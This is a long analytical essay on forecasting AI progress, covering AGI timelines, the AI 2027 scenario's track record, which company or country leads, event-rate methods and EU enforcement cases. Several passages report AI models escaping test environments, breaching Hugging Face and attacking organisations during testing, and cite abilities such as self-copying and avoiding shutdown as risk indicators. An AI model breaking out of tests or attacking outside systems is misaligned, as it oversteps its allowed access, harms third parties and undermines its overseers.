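LEAP's 2050 is easy to misquote. It is a conditional forecast, on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100 at all. Experts put a quarter of that conditional probability before 2039 and three-quarters before 2065. Allowing for the 20% chance of no AGI this century, the date with an even chance overall is about 2057. (This treats the panel's medians as though they came from one person, which is only roughly right.)

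Another answer from the same survey is hard to reconcile with that date. On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of mattering at least as much as agriculture by 2040, but their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by then. Either they think AI can transform the world without meeting the strict definition of AGI, or they did not compare the two answers. The 35% is probably the more relevant figure for transformative AI.

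The panel answered before the autumn's results in mathematics and before METR's study. It was also too cautious about the near term. In late 2025 its median expert expected AI to score 33% on the hard problems of the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score shortly after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The miss is smaller than it sounds, because 33% is only 5 problems out of 15, and earlier models had together solved three.

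Forecasts from the AI Futures Project have the opposite problem because they change a lot. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he put the chance that AI would be able to replace human researchers before 2029 at 50%. By November he and all his co-authors expected it in 2027, mainly because of METR's study. Even in the boldest version of their August model, a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance.

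Revising the forecast is the right response to such a big surprise. But if one redacted study of one company can move it by a year or more, another study could do the same. The forecasters' separate methods in November gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods used the same estimates of AI's contribution at Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

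Others have moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will be testable very soon. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research tried to make that prediction precise enough to score, and thought it unlikely to come true.

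### How AI 2027 has done so far

A detailed scenario lets people check a forecast before its final date. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a world in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027, and soon becomes superhuman. 2027 was the authors' most likely single year, but their median was later, which can happen when a forecast has an early peak and a long tail of later dates.

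*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated how fast each measured quantity had moved compared with its pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, were predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June.

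They found that, overall, progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July 2026 new data had raised that figure to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%. The Automated Coder would arrive in 2028 at 65% of the scenario's pace, and in mid-2027 at 75%.

The grade also depends on the averaging method. The 65% figure weights each category of prediction equally. Weighting each individual prediction equally would have given 75% in February, so the choice of method made as much difference as five months of new data.

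The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and averaging hides the more serious problem that this measure was the furthest behind. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, the speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted, and that the 65% average mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-center construction. One of the authors replied that revenue, which does reflect real use, had since overtaken the scenario's prediction.

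Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if the estimate in METR's later study is right, the AI-driven speed-up is now five months ahead of the scenario. In February, the overall grade made the scenario look more on track than the speed-up, its central mechanism, was. By November, the speed-up may have been ahead of the scenario while the rest was behind. Anyone grading the scenario again should therefore report the speed-up separately.

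### What would tell the three views apart?

Next year's benchmark scores probably won't settle this question. When Epoch AI checked forecasts of AI progress in 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The two groups had mostly agreed about the near term and disagreed about what would follow from it.

A slowdown in compute growth would be more informative. The largest companies' spending plans suggest that compute may grow somewhat more slowly in 2027 than in recent years. On the input view, capabilities should then improve more slowly too, perhaps after a delay. If capabilities instead keep improving at the same rate or faster, something else must be driving them, most likely AI's own contribution.

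Repeating METR's study would test the feedback view directly. One version of the AI Futures Model uses an assumed AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. The part above 1 grew 3.5-fold in those six months. At that rate, the speed-up would be about 3.5 by May 2027. A reading near 1.7 then would suggest that AI gives research a one-time boost rather than a growing one. It would also help to know whether OpenAI and Google find a similar speed-up on a shared index.

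Another marker comes from Sarma and colleagues, who argue that planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far away if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. OpenAI's 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks doesn't measure the same thing, though it is close to half, because it leaves out choosing what to work on and deciding whether the results are any good.

If the missing-idea view is right, models should keep improving on problems that a computer can check but stay unreliable at open-ended work, such as planning research or running a project, even with much more compute. A new method, perhaps from a company with few chips, would then close the gap abruptly. If the gap instead closes gradually as existing methods are scaled up, that would be strong evidence against the view. A gap that persists through 2027 would be weaker evidence for it, because the threshold could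 just be further away than the optimists thought.

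## Can anyone forecast which company or country will lead?

If AI has begun to speed up AI research, the leader could pull further ahead, so rivals and governments want to know who that will be. Forecasters can usually name the leading company a month ahead, but at six months they have little basis for choosing among two or three companies. The leading country is easier to forecast because the United States' lead over China is usually larger than any one company's lead over its nearest rival.

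### Who leads depends on the measure

| Meaning of "lead" | Leader in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Best public model, Artificial Analysis' index | Anthropic |
| Best public model, Epoch AI's index | Anthropic and OpenAI, roughly tied |
| Best public model, Arena's text votes | Google |
| Best unreleased model | Unknown outside the companies |
| Most compute owned | Google |
| Largest known data center | SpaceXAI |
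| Most revenue from AI models | Anthropic |
| Most users | Probably OpenAI, though companies count users differently |

On 17 November, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Nine days later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked Astra first on 206 professional tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), but called it bad at software engineering.

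Revising a ranking can also change the order. On 9 September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied for first on the Artificial Analysis index at 53. After Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index in October, Astra scored 57 and Fable 5.1 no more than 55. On the new version's nine tests, six models from five companies came first at least once.

Outsiders can't rank unreleased models at all. A company can be ahead in private while a rival leads in public.

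The ranking of companies by revenue and promised spending on compute has also been changing quickly. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and Parekh put OpenAI's at about $70 billion in late November. In early September, Parekh put promised spending on compute at $750 billion for OpenAI and $517 billion for Anthropic. By late November, Anthropic's total had risen to $895 billion, while OpenAI's was still $750 billion.

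### Why smooth progress does not reveal the winner

Suppose one company leads another by 2 points on an index. Each month the difference between them moves by a typical 1.5 points, with no tendency in either direction. (Both figures are assumptions.) Independent monthly moves add up with the square root of time, so after *t* months

chance that the present leader is ahead = Φ(2 ÷ (1.5 × √*t*))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations. After six months the difference has typically moved by 1.5 × √6 = 3.7 points. The original lead is then worth only 0.54 standard deviations, and Φ(0.54) is 71%.

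| Chance that the present leader | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| is ahead, with one rival | 91% | 71% | 61% |
| has been ahead the whole time, with one rival | 82% | 41% | 21% |
| is ahead, with three rivals that all start 2 points behind | 80% | 48% | 36% |

The formula does not include the pace of progress. If both companies improve by 14 points a year, each gains 28 points in two years, and a forecaster who knew this exactly would still give the present leader a 61% chance of being ahead at the end. Advances that both companies share, such as better chips or published research, cancel out. The gap between them depends on events at one company, such as a delayed release or a good training run.

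Real gaps may change by more than the assumed 1.5 points a month. On the index scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, the gap between OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's moved by a typical 3.8 points a quarter over the previous year. If monthly changes are independent, that is about 2.2 points a month, which would lower the six-month figure from 71% to 64%.

Even the current leader can be unclear. When Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, it was 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, but the 90% range around each score was about six points wide. Later estimates can also change which model appears to have led in the past. An earlier set of Epoch AI's scores had Google's Gemini 3 Pro ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, by 154.0 to 152.0, while the newer set had GPT-5.2 Pro ahead, by 155.1 to 153.1.

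### How often the leader has changed

On those newer scores, the top place passed from one company to another nine times between March 2023 and June 2026. A tenth change came in September, when GPT-6 Astra put OpenAI back in front, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI. This is about one change every four months. (The 17 changes mentioned at the start counted models, and a company often overtakes itself.)

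But OpenAI led on about 86% of days up to June 2026. Google and Anthropic each took the lead twice before OpenAI won it back, and none of those four turns lasted more than 12 weeks. This counts against the driftless model above, because a forecaster who always picked OpenAI would have done very well. One explanation is that OpenAI had a lasting advantage, such as a head start on reasoning models, which its rivals' releases hid only briefly.

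But nobody knew in 2023 that the share would be 86%. The advantage also does not appear on every ranking. OpenAI won none of the monthly Arena contests from August 2025 to August 2026. Arena and Epoch AI's index ranked the same company first at the end of only four of those 13 months.

Revenue trends did point to a change of leader. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew another 3.5-fold by August 2026, to an annual rate of $105 billion. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was earning $9 billion a year and OpenAI about $21 billion. Anthropic's revenue had grown ninefold that year and OpenAI's perhaps 3.5-fold. If both trends had continued, Anthropic would have passed OpenAI in late 2026, but it had already done so by the end of July.

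A question about who will lead can therefore be forecast from trends if the competitors' growth rates differ a lot for long enough. That is rarely true of model quality, where the leading companies improve at similar rates. It may also stop being true of revenue, since Anthropic's lead shrank from about $25 billion in August to about $11 billion in late autumn.

### What prediction markets said beforehand

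No published study seems to have examined how prediction markets priced the eventual winner one, three and six months ahead, so the evidence is a handful of prices. Anthropic won Polymarket's market on which company would have the best AI model at the end of June 2026. CryptoSlate's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* (2026) shows traders giving it an 89.9% chance on 15 June. An undated copy of Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* shows 69.6%. This price was earlier, because traders had staked $5.9 million by then, compared with $15 million by 15 June. At some point before the end of July, they gave Anthropic an 84% chance of winning that month's market, which it also won.

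These forecasts were good, but a simple rule would have matched them. The lead had changed once in seven months, so a forecaster using only that rate would have given Anthropic, the previous month's leader, about an 86% chance of still leading a month later and 93% two weeks later. The traders' 89.9% is therefore weak evidence that they knew anything beyond the current ranking.

The only longer-range price is the 12% that traders gave Google about five months before the end of December 2026, when hardly anyone had bet. It is little evidence of how well markets forecast that far ahead. A proper test would check whether prices from dozens of these contests predict the winner better than the simple rule does.

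Forecasters can pick the right company but expect its rise years too soon. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists the report's 69 graded forecasts since 2018. One from 2021 was that Anthropic would establish itself as a "third pole" of research within a year. The report graded it a miss in 2022, four years before Anthropic led in revenue.

### The gap between the United States and China

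The leading company on Epoch AI's index has changed ten times since 2023, but no Chinese model has ranked first in that time. If Google has a bad year, another American company, such as OpenAI, can keep the United States ahead. The American lead also depends on chips, powered data centers and capital, which take years to build up, and export controls slow China's access to the best chips.

A bigger lead also lasts longer. If the lead is 5 points instead of 2 and the monthly variation is the same, the model above gives the present leader a 91% chance of leading after six months and a 75% chance after two years.

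Epoch AI measures how many months the best Chinese model trails the best American one. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and finds how long ago the best American model was last at that level, counting scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, the gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14.

Applying the same method to the newer scores shows why single readings of the gap mislead. On 15 July 2026 the gap was about seven months. The next day the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the gap fell to a little over four months. By 1 September it was back to almost six months, because no Chinese company had released anything better. The gap grows a day at a time and shrinks abruptly, so a forecaster should average it over a year or more.

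Stanford University's AI Index, however, concluded in April 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). It found that the two countries' models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model was only 2.7% ahead in March.

A percentage can make such a gap look smaller than it is. Epoch AI chose its scale so that GPT-5 would score 150, and it could as easily have chosen 50 or 1,050. On that scale, 2.7% is about 4 points, which is nearly four months of progress at the recent pace. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 argues for measuring the gap in time, because what matters is how long one country has an ability before the other gets it.

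The claim that the lead changed hands conflicts with Epoch AI's finding, probably because of the choice of tests. Chinese models win individual tests. Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's web development board in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led a test of computer terminal work in October. A composite index combines these results with results from tests on which Chinese models are much weaker.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of tests, even within one organisation's index. In October, Artificial Analysis found that the best model led Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-ranked model that is or will be available for anyone to download, by 3 points on the old version of its index and 12 on the new one. Private questions or answers make up 60% of the new version. Kimi's developers may have trained it to do well on public tests, or the new tests may be harder in ways that favour the leaders.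 Either way, a gap measured on well-known public tests is probably too small. A reasonable estimate of China's lag in general ability is four to seven months, and the true figure is more likely to be above that range than below it.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. It scored 139.7 on Epoch AI's index, three points behind OpenAI's o1, which had come out five weeks earlier. R1 was much cheaper to use than o1. A week later Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in one day (Nicolas, *The moat is moot*, 2026).

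Few people had expected this from DeepSeek. On 3 January Polymarket traders were betting on which company would have the best model at the end of the month. Mousterou (2025) recorded prices of 83% for Google's Gemini, 13% for ChatGPT, and less for Claude, Grok and Llama. DeepSeek fell under "Other", which was at 2%. The list shows which companies people were watching, though R1 did not need to be the best model to shock investors.

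The fall in price was much less surprising. Nicolas cites estimates that the price of any given level of ability falls 10- to 13-fold a year. Between 2021 and 2024, the price of GPT-3-level performance fell from $60 to 6 cents per million tokens (the word fragments companies bill by). Anyone who knew this could have expected a cheap equivalent of o1 within a year or so. In October 2024 the State of AI Report forecast, without naming a company, that an open model would beat o1 on a range of reasoning tests, and it later counted the forecast as correct because of R1.

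Still, R1 was early. If prices fall tenfold per year, they should fall by only about a fifth in five weeks. On the newer index scores, Epoch AI's method puts R1 about one month behind the United States, well below the usual gap. So it was moderately surprising that R1 came out when it did, and very surprising that DeepSeek was the company that made it.

Spending on AI chips was still growing fast at the end of 2025, so investors seem to have been wrong to conclude from DeepSeek's cheaper models that companies would need fewer chips overall. A forecaster who had ignored DeepSeek and extended the spending trend would have done better than one who took the crash as the end of that trend.

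### Questions about leadership that have useful answers

The table counts the companies whose best model is within 3.5 points of the leader on Epoch AI's scores. That gap equals three months of progress at 14 points a year.

| Date | Leader | Lead over next company | Companies within three months, including the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | OpenAI | 3.1 points | 2 |
| 1 December 2025 | Google | 2.8 points | 3 |
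| 1 March 2026 | OpenAI | 1.2 points | 3 |
| 1 June 2026 | OpenAI | 4.0 points | 1 |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic | 0.8 points | 2 |

Predicting that the previous quarter's leader would still lead was right only once in four attempts. The lead never exceeded 4 points, or about three and a half months of progress. There were always one to three companies near the top, though which ones changed a good deal. In September 2025 the only company close to OpenAI was xAI, and a year later xAI was more than five months behind. A sensible forecast for the end of 2027 is a lead of less than 5 points, with one to four companies within three months of the leader. This forecast rests on one year of data, and the pattern could break if one AI company speeds up its own research much more than its rivals do.

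The count also depends on how large a gap one allows. In September 2026 two companies were within three months of the leader's score, but six were within six months, two of them Chinese. A regulator deciding how many companies an agreement must cover should probably use the larger number.

The lag of open-weight models is the most useful of these quantities for anyone worried about misuse, because no company can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from three months in its October 2025 study. It also found an average gap of 8 points, which models usually take about seven months to gain, so the four-month estimate may be too low. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an ability that first appears in a closed model in January 2028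 will appear in an open-weight model between May and August.

That forecast depends on a few companies continuing to publish their best models. When Artificial Analysis tested Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights. Kimi scored 46, while the best models already available to download scored 32 and the overall leader scored 58. If Moonshot had kept Kimi closed, the best open-weight models would have trailed the leader by 26 points instead of 12.

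## Can a particular event be restated as something forecastable?

Many questions about particular events have a related question that is easier to forecast. For example, how big the lead will be is more predictable than who will lead. A forecaster can also ask how often such events happen, how large they get, how far a case has moved through its stages, or what else would probably happen in the same scenario. Each substitute drops part of the original question, so it only helps people who don't need that part answered.

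### Counting events

Nobody can say which company's AI will next break into a stranger's computers, but it may be possible to say roughly how many such break-ins to expect in a year. Suppose events arrive independently, at an average of *L* a year. Divide *t* years into a large number *n* of short slices, each with a chance *Lt*/*n* of containing an event. The chance that every slice is empty is (1 − *Lt*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−*Lt*) as the slices get shorter. So

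chance of at least one event in *t* years = 1 − e^(−*Lt*)

At an average of 4 events a year, the chance of at least one in three months is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. Even when the rate is known exactly, the date of the next event is very uncertain. It has a 28% chance of coming within a month and a 14% chance of taking more than six months.

The formula, called the Poisson formula, fails when events cluster. Suppose events still average four a year but arrive in bursts of four, with one burst a year on average. The chance of at least one event in three months falls from 63% to 22%, while the chance of four or more rises from 2% to 22%. An emergency team staffed for the average will have nothing to do most of the time and too few people during a burst.

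The break-ins that AI companies disclosed in summer 2026 look like a cluster. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations during testing. The four cases involved only two companies' models and probably had the same cause, which is that models had become good enough at hacking to break into other systems when a test left them a way out. Counting the cases as four independent events would make the rate of such break-ins look better established than it is.

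A record with no events still sets an upper limit on the rate. If the rate is *L* per year, the chance of seeing no events in *n* years is e^(−*Ln*). This drops below 5% when *L* exceeds about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the highest rate that fits the record at the usual 95% standard. TSMC's 39 years without a war over Taiwan rule out a constant yearly risk above about 8%, but 8% is still high. When the record is short, the limit is too high to be useful. The European Commission has been able to fine companies under the EU's AI Act only since 2 August 2026, and four months without a fine are compatible with a rate of up to nine a year.

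### What a count of AI incidents measures

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, drawn largely from news reports. According to Stanford University's AI Index, it recorded 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than for 2023, which implies about 149 that year. If incidents are independent, a yearly count typically varies by about its square root, so chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 20 between the two years. The actual difference was 84, which is too large to attribute to chance alone.

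The count does not show what changed, because it is a product of three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents reported

Use can be estimated separately. Daily use among American workers, for example, grew by about 54% a year between mid-2023 and early 2026. If use elsewhere grew at a similar pace and reporting stayed the same, incidents per unit of use hardly changed, even though the count rose by more than half. If journalists also became 25% more likely to report an incident, incidents per unit of use fell by about a fifth. These comparisons are rough because the periods differ and many incidents don't involve office workers.

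Reporting is the hardest of the three to measure. A forecaster can track only incidents that would nearly always reach the news, such as deaths. If their number grows more slowly than the total, better reporting probably explains part of the rise in the total. A new law requiring companies to report incidents would raise the count in its first year even if AI had become safer.

For a forecast of the count itself, the growth rate matters far more than chance. Extrapolating from the 2023 and 2024 counts alone gives about 890 incidents in 2027 if growth continues at 56% a year, but about 485 if the count rises by 84 every year. The Poisson error on 890 is about 30, so a range of 890 give or take 60 would be far too narrow, even though it applies the formula correctly.

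### Asking how large losses will get

A count treats a chatbot's rude answer and a shut-down hospital as one incident each. The next restatement asks how often losses exceed a given size. A common rule for this is the power law:

losses a year above size *x* = *N* × (*m* ÷ *x*)^*α*

*N* is the number of losses a year above a minimum size *m*, and *α* sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. The minimum should be high enough that nearly every loss above it gets recorded. The table assumes an invented rate of 20 losses a year above $1 million.

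| Loss above | Number a year if *α* = 0.8 | Number a year if *α* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20 | 20 |
| $10 million | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| $100 million | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| $1 billion | 0.08 | 0.005 |

The expected frequency of a billion-dollar loss is once in 13 years in one column and once in 200 years in the other, but a record of a few dozen losses, nearly all under $10 million, could not reliably distinguish between the two.

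Distributions like these have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are common enough to dominate the total. The largest loss can outweigh all the others combined, whereas the tallest person in a stadium adds almost nothing to the crowd's combined height. When *α* is 0.8, the total of a long series of losses is on average only about five times the largest loss, however many losses there are. The average loss then never settles at a fixed value, because a new record eventually pulls it up.

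European fines show the effect on a small scale. By July 2026 the Commission had issued three fines under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, of €120 million on X, €200 million on Temu and €550 million on AliExpress. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AliExpress Hit with $629 Million EU Fine* (2026) called the third a record. The first two averaged €160 million, but the third was larger than both together and raised the average to €290 million. Three fines are too few to establish a power law, but they show that an average of two can be a poor guide to the next.

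Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's revenue pace in late October 2026, the cap would be about $2.4 billion. Damage from an AI accident has no such cap, so planners should ask how likely it is to exceed what they could cope with, rather than how large it would be on average. Questions about the size of the damage also suit officials who judge disaster management by the harm it avoids, as the former US homeland security official Juliette Kayyem did at a conference described in Harvard Kennedy School (2026).

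### Splitting an event into stages

When an event can only happen after a series of earlier steps, a forecaster estimates the chance of each step given that the previous one has happened, and multiplies the results. A fine by the European Commission is a good example, because the law sets out the steps and the Commission publishes the date of each.

*Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists the steps under that law: requests for information, a formal investigation, preliminary findings that the company broke the law, and a final decision, which can include a fine. A company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments before the final decision. The table counts companies in the European Commission's case log up to 24 July 2026, using the date each company first reached a step.

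| Step | Companies that reached it | Share that got there from the step before | Median time since the step before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | 18 | | |
| Formal proceedings | 11 | 10 of 18 (56%) | 9 months |
| Preliminary findings | 8 | 8 of 11 (73%) | 10 months |
| Fine | 3 | 3 of 8 (38%) | 13 months |

(One of the 11 companies faced proceedings without any information request in the log.)

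Multiplying the three shares gives a 15% chance that a company that receives an information request will be fined. The Commission often sends one company several requests, so the result depends heavily on whether we count companies or requests. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission sent about 100 requests in 2024 and opened nine formal proceedings, so about 9% of requests led to proceedings that year, compared with 56% of companies.

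The 15% also underestimates how often cases end in a fine, because it counts undecided cases as if they had ended without one. Six of the 11 companies have faced proceedings only since May 2025, and the Commission had fined none of those six by July 2026. It had fined three of the five whose proceedings began earlier.

### The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October 2026 about the summer's break-ins, and in early December both companies were still at this first step. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

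A chance of about 80% that proceedings open by the end of January seems reasonable, because the word of people who know about the Commission's plans is much better evidence than a base rate. Proceedings by then would look unlikely from the DSA record alone, since only one of the 18 companies, X, faced them within three and a half months of its first request.

A fine would take much longer. In the three DSA cases that ended in a fine, the Commission took 19, 24 and 28 months from opening proceedings to impose it. At that pace, proceedings that open in December or January would lead to a fine between July 2028 and May 2029. A fine by the end of 2027 would have to come within about a year of opening, far faster than in any of the three cases, so the probability is probably no more than 2%. The probability of a fine by the end of 2028 is best estimated from the five older DSA cases, two of which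 led to a fine within 24 months of opening.

That 40% should be lowered because the law is less clear here. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. If these doubts halve the chance, each company has a 20% chance of a fine by the end of 2028 once proceedings open, and a 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% chance overall. The halving is a judgment that no data directly support.

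The chance that at least one of the two cases ends in a fine is between 16% and 29%. It would be 29% if the cases were independent, but both depend on the same exemption, so about 20% is a better guess.

The rules don't require a quicker decision. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a company gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission can fine the company up to five years after the conduct, and each new request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years.

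The Commission may also settle. On 30 November 2026, in a case opened in April 2024, it made promises from Meta binding, so Meta must let users report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20 (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026). Three days later, it issued new preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in proceedings also opened in April 2024 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). A single investigation can therefore lead to a settlement on one issue and a fine on another.

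Meta trains large AI models, so a fine over scam advertisements might count as a fine on "an AI company". In the three completed cases, the fine came 10 to 17 months after preliminary findings. The same interval would put a fine on Meta between October 2027 and May 2028. The Commission has also been investigating X's chatbot Grok under the DSA since January 2026, and in August it brought ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules. If a DSA fine on any of these companies counts, a fine by the end of 2028 is more likely than not. If only a fine under the AI Act counts, the probability is about 20%.

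Breaking an event into parts can make a forecast worse. Small errors at each step compound, so four steps at 90% each give 66%, while four at 80% give 41%. People can also overlook a route that skips steps. In an urgent case, the Commission can take a model off the European market before it opens proceedings. That would hurt a company far more than most fines, but a forecast of the fine leaves it out. Listing separate ways an event could happen can also inflate the estimate, as it did when Hickman added up those in which Xi Jinping might lose his post.

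### Conditional forecasts and clusters of questions

If an event is too remote or too vague for stages, a forecaster can ask how its probability would change if something nearer happened. The two conditional forecasts must then average out to the overall one:

P(event) = P(indicator) × P(event if indicator) + P(no indicator) × P(event if no indicator)

Sarma and colleagues want policy forecasts built around such conditional questions, because officials who are told only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether anything they do would change it. They also suggest tying policy reviews to observable indicators, such as AI that can complete a several-week software project on its own.

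However, a conditional forecast doesn't measure cause and effect. Suppose forecasters put the yearly chance of a war over Taiwan at 2% if Washington leaves its export controls alone and 5% if it tightens them. Tightening the controls wouldn't necessarily add three points of risk, since Washington might tighten them because it already expects a war. Also, only one of the two forecasts can be scored, because the other condition never happens.

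Several indicators together can show whether a broader scenario is unfolding. If a scenario starts at 10%, and an indicator is three times as likely in that scenario as outside it, seeing the indicator raises the chance to 25%. Three such indicators raise it to 75%, but only if they are independent. If the scenario is that the EU enforces its AI Act strictly, for example, formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week would count as little more than one indicator, because they would not be independent.

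### An attempt to find what would settle the argument over AI risk

The most careful test of this method concerned whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. In April and May 2023, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed on this question. They defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would never recover. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other 11 were concerned experts, whom the researchers found largely through the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

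Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and held video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%, though many who changed their minds gave reasons unrelated to the discussions. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

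Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. To rank a crux, the researchers needed its probability and each person's estimate of catastrophe under either answer. Two of their illustrations show what a fairly good crux looks like:

| | Chance of catastrophe now | If the crux happens (20% likely) | If it does not |
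|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

For at least half of each group, the best question was 5% to 10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe happens.

Informing each side is easier than bringing the two together. One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would move them, while its absence would reassure the concerned, because years of progress would have passed without such abilities. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. AI's near-term economic effects, which people argue about constantly,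 were not strong cruxes.

Part of the reason is that a consistent forecaster can't expect her estimate to change on average, or she would change it now. So if two people give the same odds on an indicator, the gap between their estimates on the larger question will, on average, be at least as wide after the answer is known as before. Only an indicator on which they give different odds can be expected to narrow the gap, and these groups disagreed mainly about what would happen after 2030. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

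Changing the question reduced the disagreement far more than the debate did. The two groups' forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 had differed by more than a hundredfold. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low well-being, the groups' medians were 40% and 30%. But the broader question leaves out when the harm would come, which matters most to anyone deciding what to do this decade.

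The exact figures would surely differ in another group, because there were only 22 participants and the researchers chose them because they disagreed. The researchers also did not ask how the cruxes were related, so nobody knows how far answering several of them together would have closed the gap.

### When restating fails

Forecasting from a past rate assumes that the causes of past events will keep working in the same way. Mathematicians solved one Millennium Prize problem in the 26 years to the end of 2025. At that rate, two would be solved in the same year about once in 1,400 years, but two were solved in 2026, both with AI's help. The old rate described how fast people solved such problems, and by 2026 they had help from AI that hardly existed when the record began.

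Other events have no past cases to count. A forecaster can count similar events instead, but only if they share the features that decide the outcome. Cases under the Digital Services Act can be used to forecast a fine under the AI Act, for example, because the two laws share an enforcer and much of their procedure. For human extinction caused by AI, participants in the 2023 study chose different comparisons. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned participants started from the species that humans have wiped out. More data would not settle which comparison is right.

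An accurate rate can be used to forecast how many accidents will happen, but not who the next victim will be or when. An insurer that covers a thousand hospitals can set its premiums from the number of AI accidents it expects among them. A hospital that wants to predict whether its own system will fail needs to know about that system in particular.

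## Are forecasts of trend-like AI questions in fact more accurate?

Nobody seems to have properly tested whether forecasts of trend-like AI questions are more accurate. Four forecasting exercises give indirect evidence, which is mixed. Some of the worst misses were about AI revenue and training compute, which had grown fast for years. Forecasters mostly underestimated their growth, and in several cases simply extrapolating the trend would have been more accurate.

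### Why the scores are hard to compare

Forecasts of events usually get a Brier score, where lower is better, and this makes rare events look easy to forecast. Suppose 20 events each have a 5% chance of happening, and one of them does. Someone who says 0% every time scores 0.05 on average. Someone who knows the odds perfectly and is asked whether a total will exceed its median will say 50% and score 0.25, which is five times as high.

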